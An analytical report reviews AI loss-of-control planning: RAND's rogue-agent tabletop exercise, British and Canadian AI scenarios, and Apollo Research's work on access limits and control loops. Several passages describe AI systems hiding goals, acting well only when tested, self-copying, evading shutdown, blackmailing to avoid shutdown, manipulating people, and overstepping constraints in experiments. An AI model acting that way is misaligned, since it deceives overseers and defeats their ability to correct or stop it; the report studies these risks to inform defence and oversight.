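Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attack might have infected, and in all four they questioned whether the United States could do it on a large scale. They were therefore interested in a targeted shutdown, which would stop the riskiest cyber-physical systems and leave the rest running. From their discussions, such a shutdown would require officials to:

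1. know which systems are in use and who operates them;
2. find the weakness that the attacker used, and the other machines that have it;
3. reach the companies that make, sell and run those machines, some of them abroad;
4. stop each machine in a way that works even if its software is compromised;
5. keep essential services going by hand or with backup equipment.

The players were stuck at the first step. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, with the most vulnerable first. Instead, they used critical sectors such as energy and water, which are too broad for an official to identify which pumping station to disconnect.

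A total shutdown would need much less information but would do more damage. The medicine company with its 400 drones would face the same difficulty. If it did not know which drones were infected, it could ground them all to protect the people below, but the clinics would get no deliveries. The players knew that their emergency measures would have such side effects, and asked for estimates of the social and economic harm.

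For the fourth step, some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker who controls a machine's software could make it ignore an order to stop. A manual switch is hard to defeat remotely but slow to use. If a city had 10,000 driverless vehicles and 100 technicians who each needed ten minutes per vehicle, shutting them all down would take nearly seventeen hours, not counting travel. A radio-controlled switch would be faster but easier to abuse.

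Two groups discussed such switches while backcasting and raised concerns about security and civil rights. A government that could stop any networked car in an emergency could also violate civil rights by stopping the cars of people on their way to a protest.

The 1995 players had been more sceptical about shutdowns. According to Molander and colleagues, they broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted it would even be possible in a crisis. But they were considering whole infrastructures, whereas the 2025 players wanted a more selective shutdown. The 2025 players may also have got the idea partly from the organisers, since in RAND's outline of the first turn, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents.

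### What else the players lacked

Smith and colleagues usually state how many groups raised a need:

| What players wanted | Runs in which they raised it |
|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of machines | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care | All four |
| A way to counterattack the rogue AI agent | All four |
| International cooperation, including with China | All four |
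| Plans for communicating with the public | Two |
| Communications that the agent had not compromised | One |

The number of groups that raised a point is a poor measure of its importance, as the last row shows. All four groups recommended responses that required officials to coordinate with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but apparently only one pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. Much of the rest of the plan depends on trusted communications. Without them, officials could not be sure that an order to disconnect a power station had arrived, or that it came from the government.

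Players also wanted the ability to analyse AI models rapidly. Investigators would capture copies of the agent, work out what threat it posed and where it came from, and design countermeasures. The players were unsure whether the government should build this capability itself or rely on AI companies, where most of the experts work. A partnership would be quicker to set up, but the company that knew the agent best might be the one that had released it, and might have legal reasons to say little. The government would also need data from the owners of the infected networks, because it could not see most of the agent's behaviour.

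According to Girven, rapid analysis was also a theme of Two Moonshots, another scenario in the series. In that scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to achieve AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have achieved it already. The request for rapid analysis came up in two very different crises, so it probably does not depend on the details of either one, although the same institution designed both exercises.

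In the second turn, the players also wanted to understand the agents' motives. Officials can study a hostile government's history and ask what it wants, but the agents in the scenario did not communicate, so the players could infer their motives only from their behaviour. The players asked for rules of engagement for this new kind of threat, so that officials would not have to write them during an attack.

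The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. The more severe options conflict with the players' other aims, because a pulse could also destroy the utilities and hospitals they were trying to save. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) later examined high-altitude pulses, a shutdown of the global internet and the use of specialised AI. He chose them as extreme measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

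At least some players in every run expected that defending against AI would require more AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during an attack. Such a plan would conflict with the plan to isolate data centres, since defensive AI also needs computing power. Officials would have to decide in advance which data centres to protect for defensive AI.

Above all, the players lacked an overall plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They wanted one, and believed the government had not done the thinking it required. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly complains that very little work covers what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. He proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and measures that escalate in stages for adversarial ones. Officials using his scheme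 would still have to determine which kind they faced.

### The channel to China

Players in all four runs thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI agent, and that a back channel would have to exist beforehand. The US and China have since taken a step in that direction. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

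Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported just before the summit that mistrust and American accusations of AI theft were obstacles. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

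The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China should each be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their own models. Such warnings would help if a Chinese or American developer knew that it had lost control of an agent. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, however, nobody knows that an agent is involved, let alone whose it is. It would then be more useful for one side to tell the other that it has suffered the same attack and does not know who did it, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe that.

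### Whether civilians should destroy machines

Two groups discussed what to tell the public. In the first turn they mostly wanted to prevent panic. In the second, they also considered how people might defend themselves, and disagreed about what the government should encourage.

Some players argued that the threat might call for something like civil defence, with members of the public possibly destroying potentially dangerous machines. Machines would be everywhere, they said, and soldiers and police could not reach them all. Others replied that vigilantes could worsen the damage and destroy systems the country needed to end the crisis. The two groups agreed only that the government would need effective messages whatever it decided.

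Much depends on whether an ordinary person could recognise an infected machine. Somebody who sees a delivery robot ramming a door has good reason to disable it. But a robot standing still on a pavement may be infected, or its operator may have ordered it to stop, perhaps with medicine inside. A government could start by asking people to switch off and unplug their own machines. This is reversible, unlike smashing them, but it would do nothing about machines that belong to somebody else.

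### The evidence from four runs

Like the Institute for Security and Technology's exercises, Robot Insurgency is not evidence that loss of control is likely, because the loss of control was written into the story.

The players were also a small, selected group. RAND looked for people whose government posts had involved AI policy or national security, then added others who had shown an interest in AI or whom its own experts recommended. Such people may accept the premise more readily than most. They may also know less than, for example, a water company manager about practical matters such as how long it takes to run a pumping station by hand.

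RAND analysts who had watched the sessions drew the themes from written notes. They included needs that the players never stated but the discussion seemed to imply, which gave the analysts considerable freedom. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs and does not give separate results for each group, so readers cannot compare the committee of officials with the one made up mostly of junior analysts. Still, a need raised by two such different groups is less likely to reflect the habits of one profession.

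The finding about attribution is more reliable than the size of the sample suggests. RAND had asked the players to consider who was responsible, so their long discussion of it is weak evidence that the question matters. But they cared about the answer because preparing to fight China would make it very difficult to work closely with China, and readers can assess that reasoning without relying on the sample.

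The players' alarm is weaker evidence. In the 1995 exercise, Molander and colleagues noticed that participants took the threat more seriously the longer they spent learning about it and debating it. They may have come to understand a real danger, or two hours spent on a frightening scenario may have the same effect whether or not the danger is real. Asking players for their views again some months later would help to distinguish these explanations.

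Nobody played China, so the exercise also can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an offer of help or to an American mobilisation. The researchers of 1993 had avoided two-sided games to keep their groups comparable, and RAND's format is also one-sided. A second team playing the Chinese leadership, with its own casualties and doubts about who had attacked, would test the choice that divided the players most.

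In future runs, RAND may give players some of the things earlier players asked for, such as rapid attribution or better protected infrastructure, and ask them to criticise response plans it has prepared. If players who know early that an agent is responsible still cannot agree on what to do, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

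## British and Canadian scenarios for advanced AI

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to give civilian departments a shared set of futures for testing their policies. It covers the years before a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, where players learned that rogue AI agents had spread around the world but not how the agents had gained so much access. In two of the report's five futures, AI systems escape human control. In another, the systems mostly do what their operators want, but people gradually lose their influence over decisions. A Canadian workshop on similar topics in 2025 treated escape from human control and gradual loss of influence as separate dangers.

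### From uncertainties to stories

GO-Science builds its AI scenarios from "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly affect the future of AI but could turn out very differently. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains how the office developed its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team grouped 27 uncertainties under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Each heading had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team discarded inconsistent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

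For the 2026 set, GO-Science added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The scores are relative to what seems plausible in 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems well ahead of those of early 2026. The six scales allow 15,625 combinations. The five scenarios cover very few of these, and none combines the highest capability with good security.

GO-Science did not estimate how likely any scenario is. It also left out new action by the British government, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. So when people stop supervising AI in a scenario, no British regulator has tried to prevent it.

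### Five futures for 2030

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Authority of AI systems | Human oversight | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Often limited by law, public opinion and safety concerns | Workers manage several agents and check on them periodically | Repetitive precision work in places such as factories |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Often significant | Periodic checks, but some operators lose control | As in Slow Burn |
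| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Agents do much of the work within limits that people set | People stay in the loop for most tasks | Some work in changing surroundings, mostly in industry |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Agents carry out entire projects | People approve major strategy but override AI less and less | As in Augmented Growth, with growing job losses in manufacturing |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system controls critical systems | People nearly always approve advice they struggle to understand | Complex work in many industries; some states develop drone swarms |

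The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI but very different outcomes. In Open Frontier, free-to-download "open-weight" models have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones, and anyone can remove their safeguards. Operators sometimes lose control through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from agent to agent. The rogue systems run vast numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown. GO-Science thus treats loss of control as possible without AGI. But it says AI in this scenario needs intermittent human help and struggles with open-ended tasks, and it does not explain how such systems would survive on their own.

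Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also start from the same capability. In the first, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, while in the second, competition pushes them out. Even the more hopeful scenario may involve less human control than a military reader might assume, because the glossary counts people as "in the loop" if they keep meaningful oversight or decision-making authority. That would include a manager who reviews the output of a team of agents without approving each action, whom an officer would describe as "on the loop".

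In Take-Off, the leading American system acquired hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Its operators dismiss the concerns because they are racing China, and they give it control of critical systems.

Robots appear in all five scenarios, mainly as workers. None involves a hijacked fleet like RAND's, and the danger in Take-Off comes from software. Departments can add such details, as the Department of Health and Social Care did when it adapted three scenarios for hospitals and care services. The department assumed advanced AI and left out Open Frontier, the scenario where less capable systems escape.

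### From Knife Edge to Take-Off

Officials prepared the earlier British set of scenarios quickly for the Bletchley Park summit and published it in April 2025. In one scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large company launches a system that it calls AGI. The system can work on a task for weeks with little or no supervision, and engineers have connected it to robots with carefully designed safeguards. It has passed every agreed check, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or is behaving well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

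Most people in this scenario are content. AI has raised productivity, few jobs have disappeared overall, and some employers have shortened the working week. GO-Science therefore asks how anyone could pause the system to deal with a safety concern once people depended on it. Some of the experts it consulted found a catastrophic outcome by 2030 implausible, while others thought it worth planning for.

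The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* summarises a second scenario from 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", with a different source of danger. Open-source agents with no hidden aims of their own pursue the tasks people set them so single-mindedly that they take over other people's data and computing power. Some of their users do have hidden aims.

GO-Science merged Knife Edge and a second scenario into Take-Off, which has a safety score of 1, down from Knife Edge's 4. It says the new score reflects the themes more accurately and brings in those of the second scenario, which had already scored 1. New evidence probably mattered as well. In October 2023 the UK government reported that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, often got stuck in a loop. But the evidence behind the 2026 scenarios includes experiments in which models deceived people, pretended to share their users' aims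 and used blackmail to avoid shutdown.

The merger makes the threat clearer but removes the uncertainty for readers of Take-Off, who know from the start that the system is misaligned, although the officials in the story do not. Anyone who uses the scenario for a tabletop exercise could restore the uncertainty by withholding the section on security from the players.

GO-Science's 2023 safety score combined how AI systems behave with how far people had let them run critical systems. Its 2026 security score covers behaviour and misuse, while the freedom people give AI now counts towards adoption. Separating the two is sensible, but a high security score no longer implies that people are in charge. Transformation Economy scores 4 for security although people no longer take part in most cognitive work. GO-Science expects better security to reduce supervision, because organisations will give more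 freedom to systems they trust.

In 2023, the UK government wrote that an AI system could threaten human existence only if it outpaced safety measures, gained control over critical systems and avoided being switched off. Many experts thought this highly unlikely. In Take-Off, however, people hand critical systems over to the AI, so it does not have to seize them.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing scenarios for AI and national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the results.

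The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading developers, which makes 30 possible futures. They chose five, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them:

- In AI Stall, progress almost stops but businesses and governments adopt existing AI widely.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI remains just short of AGI, and people depend on it more and more.
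- In Hypercompetition, several companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- In Hyperpower, a single company or state controls the only one.
- In Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota publish no participant ratings of how likely or dangerous the scenarios were. They themselves consider a stall unlikely and human control of a superintelligence highly unrealistic on short timescales, but they included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. One participant said the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence. In the group that discussed a Chinese monopoly, some called it the worst thing that could happen, and nobody identified a benefit. These few comments from a closed meeting show some of what participants feared, but they are not enough to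 rank the scenarios.

The recommendations fall into two groups. The "no regrets" measures include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, limiting AI in key military decisions and keeping physical copies of essential knowledge. The "necessary bets" matter most in one future. Those for a rogue superintelligence include an international ability to prevent its development, emergency shutdown switches, stockpiles and citizen defence brigades. Planners would normally carry out the no regrets measures and only prepare the necessary bets, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to start both at once because a breakthrough could leave too little time.

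Encouraging people to adopt reliable AI widely does not belong on the "no regrets" list. The bets for the Precarious Precipice scenario include international limits on total AI adoption, and a government that had spent years promoting AI might well regret it in that future.

### Displacement without a rebellion

That conflict arises because Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe two different ways for people to lose control. In gradual displacement, each AI system may do exactly what its user wants. A company automates its decisions because its competitors have done so, and a government automates because companies and rival states move faster than its officials. Eventually people matter little to the economy or to politics.

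A rogue superintelligence has goals that conflict with human ones and is clever enough to hide them. In the Canadian scenario, it pretends to be helpful and develops useful technologies while sabotaging any that might threaten it. It hires, threatens or persuades people to do physical work for it, until its own robot factories make them unnecessary. By the time anyone recognises the danger, it is probably too late to stop it.

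The two dangers also need different remedies. Research that makes AI follow instructions more faithfully would reduce the danger of a rogue system, but it could speed up gradual displacement, because people hand more decisions to systems they can rely on. Preventing displacement would require limits on automation, which no country would want to adopt alone for fear of falling behind. The dangers can also combine. In Take-Off, people approve whatever the AI recommends, which gives a misaligned system more room to act.

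### From advice to an override nobody can afford

The steps of the gradual path are spread across the British and Canadian scenarios, though neither government sets them out as a single sequence. A hypothetical ambulance service illustrates how they could follow one another. It buys software that recommends which ambulance to send to each call, but a dispatcher still decides.

At first, the software helps ambulances arrive sooner. Good evidence supports this step. GO-Science cites studies in which AI raised productivity by up to 56 per cent on certain tasks, but it is less sure that whole firms or economies benefit as much.

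After a year of good advice, the dispatchers approve most recommendations within seconds. This is an assumption, and some of the British paper's own evidence suggests otherwise. The paper cites research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid AI even when it outperforms people. In one study, 90 per cent of participants preferred advice they believed came from a human expert. But a dispatcher with a queue of emergency calls is less free to follow her preferences than a volunteer in a study. The Patriot crew of 2003, whom the army had trained to trust their software, are a closer comparison.

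GO-Science has better evidence that developers are giving AI more authority. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly available tools that connect AI systems to outside services. Earlier finance tools mostly let AI read and analyse data, but new ones increasingly let it transfer assets or make trades. The finding does not show how carefully people checked what the AI did.

Next, the service stops teaching new dispatchers to allocate ambulances by hand, and the experienced ones retire. In Augmented Growth, workers' cognitive skills decline in this way. Participants in Ottawa feared the same decline, as did members of the public at workshops that GO-Science commissioned in 2023. None of them offered measurements. Some Patriot crews' skills did atrophy, but this is weak evidence for the fear because the US Army blamed their training, not reliance on software.

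The ambulance service becomes dependent on the software when it cuts control-room staff and sells some ambulances because the software lets it operate with fewer of both. Apollo Research calls a comparable condition in society a "state of vulnerability". The available figures show how many firms use AI, but not how many could manage without it. According to GO-Science, about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did.

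Finally, a supervisor suspects that the software is sending ambulances to the wrong calls. She can still switch it off, but the remaining staff would be slow and *S* patients would die. If she leaves it on and it is faulty, which has probability *p*, *H* patients would die. Switching it off saves lives on average only if *pH* is greater than *S*, which means *p* must be greater than *S*/*H*.

If *H* is 100 and a full staff could take over with the loss of one life, she should shut the software down on a 1 per cent suspicion that it is faulty. If staff cuts have raised *S* to 60, she needs to be more than 60 per cent sure. If they have raised it to 120, she should leave the software running even when she knows it is faulty.

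This last step is hypothetical, and neither government cites a real case. In 2023, GO-Science recommended that policymakers require developers to design ways to recall and contain AI systems well in advance. That would make it technically possible to stop a system, but the service would still need trained dispatchers and spare ambulances to limit the disruption. Ottawa's physical archives would help only if someone had practised the procedures in them.

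### The scenarios at the end of 2026

AI models have improved quickly since both groups did their work. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour when the Ottawa participants met in March 2025. GO-Science gave it as 12 hours for February 2026. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

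A table in the Canadian report defines AI Stall as AI in 2030 that resembles AI in 2025, while the accompanying story uses 2026 as its starting point. Progress since the workshop has already ruled out the 2025 version, so only the 2026 version is still possible.

The two slower British scenarios remain possible because their slowdown comes after 2028. In both, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, but is still poor at producing new insights. Progress in producing insights will be harder to measure, because an insight in strategy or diplomacy is harder to check than code.

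In the two middle scenarios, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 160 hours, roughly two and a half doublings from 27 hours. That would take about a year and a half at the seven-month doubling time GO-Science used, or about nine months at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. These calculations are not forecasts, and succeeding half the time on mostly software tasks falls well short of the reliable worker in the scenarios. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task it tried.

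The Open Frontier scenario depends on open-weight models catching up. They were about three months behind in the evidence GO-Science used, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) gives a similar figure. The scenario also links rogue systems mainly to models that anyone can modify, but leading developers were themselves testing some of the agents that broke into outside computers in 2026.

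None of this tests the steps that depend on people, such as whether dispatchers stop checking the software or forget how to work without it. An ambulance service could find out by switching the software off for one quiet hour each month, with extra staff on duty, and recording how well the dispatchers managed.

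## Apollo Research's account of how control is lost

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research argue that whole societies are likely to end up in the position of an ambulance service that cannot manage without its software. Such a service may run for years without a disaster, because the software may never develop a serious fault. The study, first published in November 2025 and since revised, grades losses of control by the harm they do, explains how a society becomes exposed to the worst ones, and proposes limits on what each AI system can reach and do.

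### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues read 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments to find out what other writers meant by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate an economic cost. They compared these 12 on two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, which includes preventing the AI from doing more damage and interrupting whatever it has already started. If an AI released a virus, for instance, engineers might switch off the AI while the virus kept spreading.

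| Grade | Severity and persistence | Example | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to stop | An AI coding agent deletes a company's database, although its user had told it to change nothing | Under $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to stop | AI systems that balance electricity grids cause long blackouts and lock out their operators, until governments remove them | $2.26 trillion |
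| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible damage, which nobody can ever stop | An AI kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones | $543.5 trillion |

Only the first of these events has happened. The estimated cost of the blackouts is based on the assumption that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months, at $10,000 to $15,000 for each megawatt-hour not supplied.

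The $1.4 billion threshold comes from the US government, which in 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They use "loss of control" only for events above the threshold, so the medicine company's stray drone would be a Deviation. They accept that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse, but they draw the line there because, of the 12 scenarios whose cost they could estimate, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none was smaller. This is fairly weak evidence, because the 28 scenarios whose cost they could not estimate may include smaller events.

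A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both measures, and the graph cannot show whether the two ever differ. They consider the measures roughly equivalent for these 12 cases and leave the exceptions to later research, but the exceptions matter to planners. An AI agent that copied itself onto thousands of servers and then did nothing would cost little, so it would rank as a Deviation even though it would be hard to remove. Conversely, one of the Bounded scenarios describes an email assistant that makes its users more anxious, at an estimated cost of $6.32 billion a year in American medical bills, but people could presumably stop using it.

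The grades also leave out the gradual displacement that worried the participants in Ottawa. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from the study because its effects are so uncertain.

### The state of vulnerability

A society is in a "state of vulnerability" when an advanced AI system has, or could get by itself, the abilities, resources and access to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Stix and colleagues compare this to a bomb that somebody has assembled but not set off.

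The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the AI stops working as intended for some other reason. For example, users of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that asking about one very rare string of letters produced an explanation of the word "distribute".

Society could reach this state if people give a powerful system too much access, perhaps to keep up with a competitor, or if the system takes access that nobody meant it to have. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers one version of the second case, in which developers use a misaligned AI for their own research and it passes its misalignment on to later systems. The map assumes that the AI is hiding its goals, so it does not cover plain malfunctions.

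The argument that loss of control becomes more likely over time has five steps:

1. AI systems will continue to become more capable.
2. Companies and governments will gain more and more by giving these systems wide access to important work.
3. Some system will therefore eventually have the means to cause serious harm.
4. Even if researchers solve misalignment, nobody can guarantee that the system will never malfunction.
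5. Society should therefore assume that a loss of control will eventually follow.

### Whether the danger must grow

Good evidence supports the first step, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The second is less certain. The AI Security Institute found that developers were giving AI tools more authority over money, but access can also shrink, as it did when California and China restricted driverless taxis in 2026. Both restrictions followed visible failures, however, and regulators have little reason to act against a system that has caused no trouble.

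Access can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company might use a coding agent on its own software. In their scenario, over several months, managers grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same hours. Each change is reasonable and no part of the system fails, but all of them weaken control because they respond to the same pressure to work faster. The researchers used public documents to construct this scenario for a generic company, and say they have not confirmed that it happens. Their work also does not show how fast vulnerability would grow in this way.

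The last two steps depend on how the risk changes from year to year. Let *h* be the chance in any one year that a trigger occurs and gets past the safeguards of a society that is already vulnerable. If *h* stays constant, the chance of at least one loss of control in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For an *h* of 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if engineers learn from small faults and halve *h* every year from 1 per cent, the chance that a loss of control ever happens is about 2 per cent.

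"Nobody can rule this out" therefore does not imply "this will eventually happen" unless one also assumes that the risk does not fall quickly. Stix and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that every new model, use or permission changes the risk, so each deployment is "a roll of the dice". That makes a steady fall less likely but does not rule one out. They also present their conclusion partly as a precaution, and it is more persuasive as a rule for planning than as a prediction.

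Apollo Research's definition of a state of vulnerability also has a problem. It says that in this state a trigger is enough to cause a loss of control, but also that good safeguards might hold off the danger, in which case a trigger would not be enough. The definition works better if "vulnerability" refers only to what the AI could do without safeguards, and planners judge the safeguards separately.

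### An AI scheduler in a warehouse

Stix and colleagues would prefer to base limits on an AI system's abilities, but experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. They therefore concentrate on three things that the people deploying the system can decide today:

- The deployment context is the system's task together with its surroundings. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
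- Affordances are what the system can reach, such as the internet, a file store or a robot's controls.
- Permissions are what it may do with them. It might be able to open a social media site, for instance, but have permission only to read.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run 600 warehouse robots, assigning their jobs and ordering their software updates. The company should first consider the context of the deployment. A day's stoppage would annoy customers if the warehouse stores garden furniture, but a stoppage could harm patients if it supplies hospitals, so the company should treat the hospital deployment as high-stakes. In either case, people work among the robots, and a bad update could affect all 600 at once.

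Next, the company should ask whether the scheduler needs each kind of access:

| Proposed access | Does the scheduler need it? | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The open internet (affordance) | No | An engineer copies updates to a server inside the warehouse |
| Staff messaging (affordance) | Only to report faults | It sends notices in a fixed format |
| Assigning jobs (permission) | Yes | It may choose routes but not change speed limits |
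| Installing updates (permission) | Only to choose a convenient time | It may install updates that an engineer has approved, on 20 robots at a time |

Stix and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an email assistant. They take away its internet access, because it doesn't need the internet to answer messages. They also take away its permission to delete messages, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it.

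The safer arrangement slows urgent repairs. Updating 600 robots in groups of 20 takes 30 rounds, so if engineers watch each group for an hour, the repair takes 30 hours. The limits also don't prevent harm from what the scheduler fails to do. If the company judges the scheduler by the number of parcels sent out, it may keep postponing a safety update that takes robots out of service. Postponing the update wouldn't exceed the scheduler's permissions, so engineers also need the power to force an update.

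Experiments support the general approach. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes tests in which researchers varied how hard they pressed an AI agent to reach its goal, whether they weakened the constraints on it, and whether an unsafe action was available. Loss of control, defined as the agent causing a forbidden effect, occurred in 55 per cent of runs that combined weakened constraints with an available unsafe action. The rate was zero without that combination, and pressure raised it only when both conditions were present. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) puts the number of runs at 1,800 and reports that the effect disappeared once the researchers restored the constraint. The rate was 62 per cent in a further 250 runs that covered ten new kinds of work and combined pressure, weakened constraints and an available unsafe action.

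The warehouse company could reasonably conclude that it should remove unsafe options as well as forbid them, so that one weakened rule does not directly cause an accident. But overstepping a boundary in a test is much less serious than a national emergency. The researchers also made the unsafe action readily available to the agents, so the results do not show what happens when an agent has to find a way to take it.

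### When the limits fail

The main objection is that these limits may not last. A capable system might gain access it wasn't given by breaking through a technical barrier or persuading someone to open it. For example, the scheduler could ask a tired supervisor for an hour of internet access, saying that 40 robots need a repair from the manufacturer's website. The request might be honest, but if the supervisor agrees and nobody closes the connection afterwards, the scheduler will still have internet access.

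Competition could have the same result without any action by the AI. If a rival updates all its robots in an hour, managers will ask why theirs take 30 hours, and they may allow updates in groups of 100, then 300.

Stix and colleagues accept both points. They propose the limits to reduce risk now and in the near future, and expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken those limits later. They advise society to avoid becoming vulnerable if possible, which may mean refusing some deployments, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, they say it should try to hold off loss of control permanently. Companies and governments would study in advance how each system might fail, test it before use, monitor it with both people and AI, restrict its effects and prepare emergency plans.

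This answers the first half of the objection better than the second. A system that gets past one barrier may still meet another, provided the barriers do not share a weakness. The AI agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 made the first half of the objection much less hypothetical. The second half, competition, is harder to answer, because a company that loosens permissions to keep up with a rival has the same reason to save money on monitoring. Stix and colleagues do not explain what would protect the later safeguards from the pressure that removed the earlier ones.

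Making someone responsible for removing access may be part of the answer. In the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority who could widen a model's use before an audit, but none who could narrow it. Developers may have such a person without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues also recommend that auditors regularly review the number and age of exceptions to an AI system's permissions. In the warehouse, auditors doing this would find the internet connection the supervisor forgot.

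### The control loop

Limits on access also assume that people know what a system is doing and can respond in time. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examine that assumption in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers developed for complicated systems in which people and machines work together. In STPA, an accident happens when control fails to keep a system within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works.

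An analyst using STPA draws the system as a loop. In the warehouse, it would run like this:

**supervisor → commands → scheduler and robots → feedback → supervisor**

| Part of the loop | In the warehouse | How it can fail without hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A supervisor with a mental picture of what the robots are doing | The picture is out of date after a software update |
| Commands | Orders to stop, slow down or install an update | An order waits for a manager's approval |
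| Machine | The scheduler and the 600 robots | The scheduler meets conditions that it never met in training |
| Feedback | Maps, alarms and reports on the supervisor's screen | A report is wrong, missing or late |

The analyst then asks how a command could be unsafe, and STPA gives four possibilities:

- The supervisor does not give a necessary command, such as an order to stop, perhaps because hospitals depend on the deliveries.
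- She gives a command that does harm, such as stopping robots where they block a fire exit.
- She gives the right command too early or too late.
- She keeps it in force for too short or too long a time, for example by restarting the robots before engineers have found the fault.

Barrett and colleagues try the method on a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages and flags possible bomb plots. In one case, the agent discovers patterns that predict plots better than the words its controllers have chosen. The controllers notice that it is ignoring the chosen words and, because they misunderstand how it works, force it to use them. They keep control of the agent but make it more likely to miss a bomb.

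The study covers a simple loop with a human controller. It leaves out AI systems that act as controllers, although the warehouse scheduler is one because it directs the robots. A fuller analysis would add a second loop inside the first, as Carlucci and colleagues do for their coding agent. The method also lists ways to fail without giving their probabilities, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

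### False and late feedback

Suppose the warehouse robots get an update that improves their brakes, but they report it as "installed" when they have only downloaded it. The supervisor sees 600 green lights and approves a higher speed, but 200 of the robots still have the old software and can't stop in time at the end of an aisle. The stop button works, but she has no reason to press it until the first collision.

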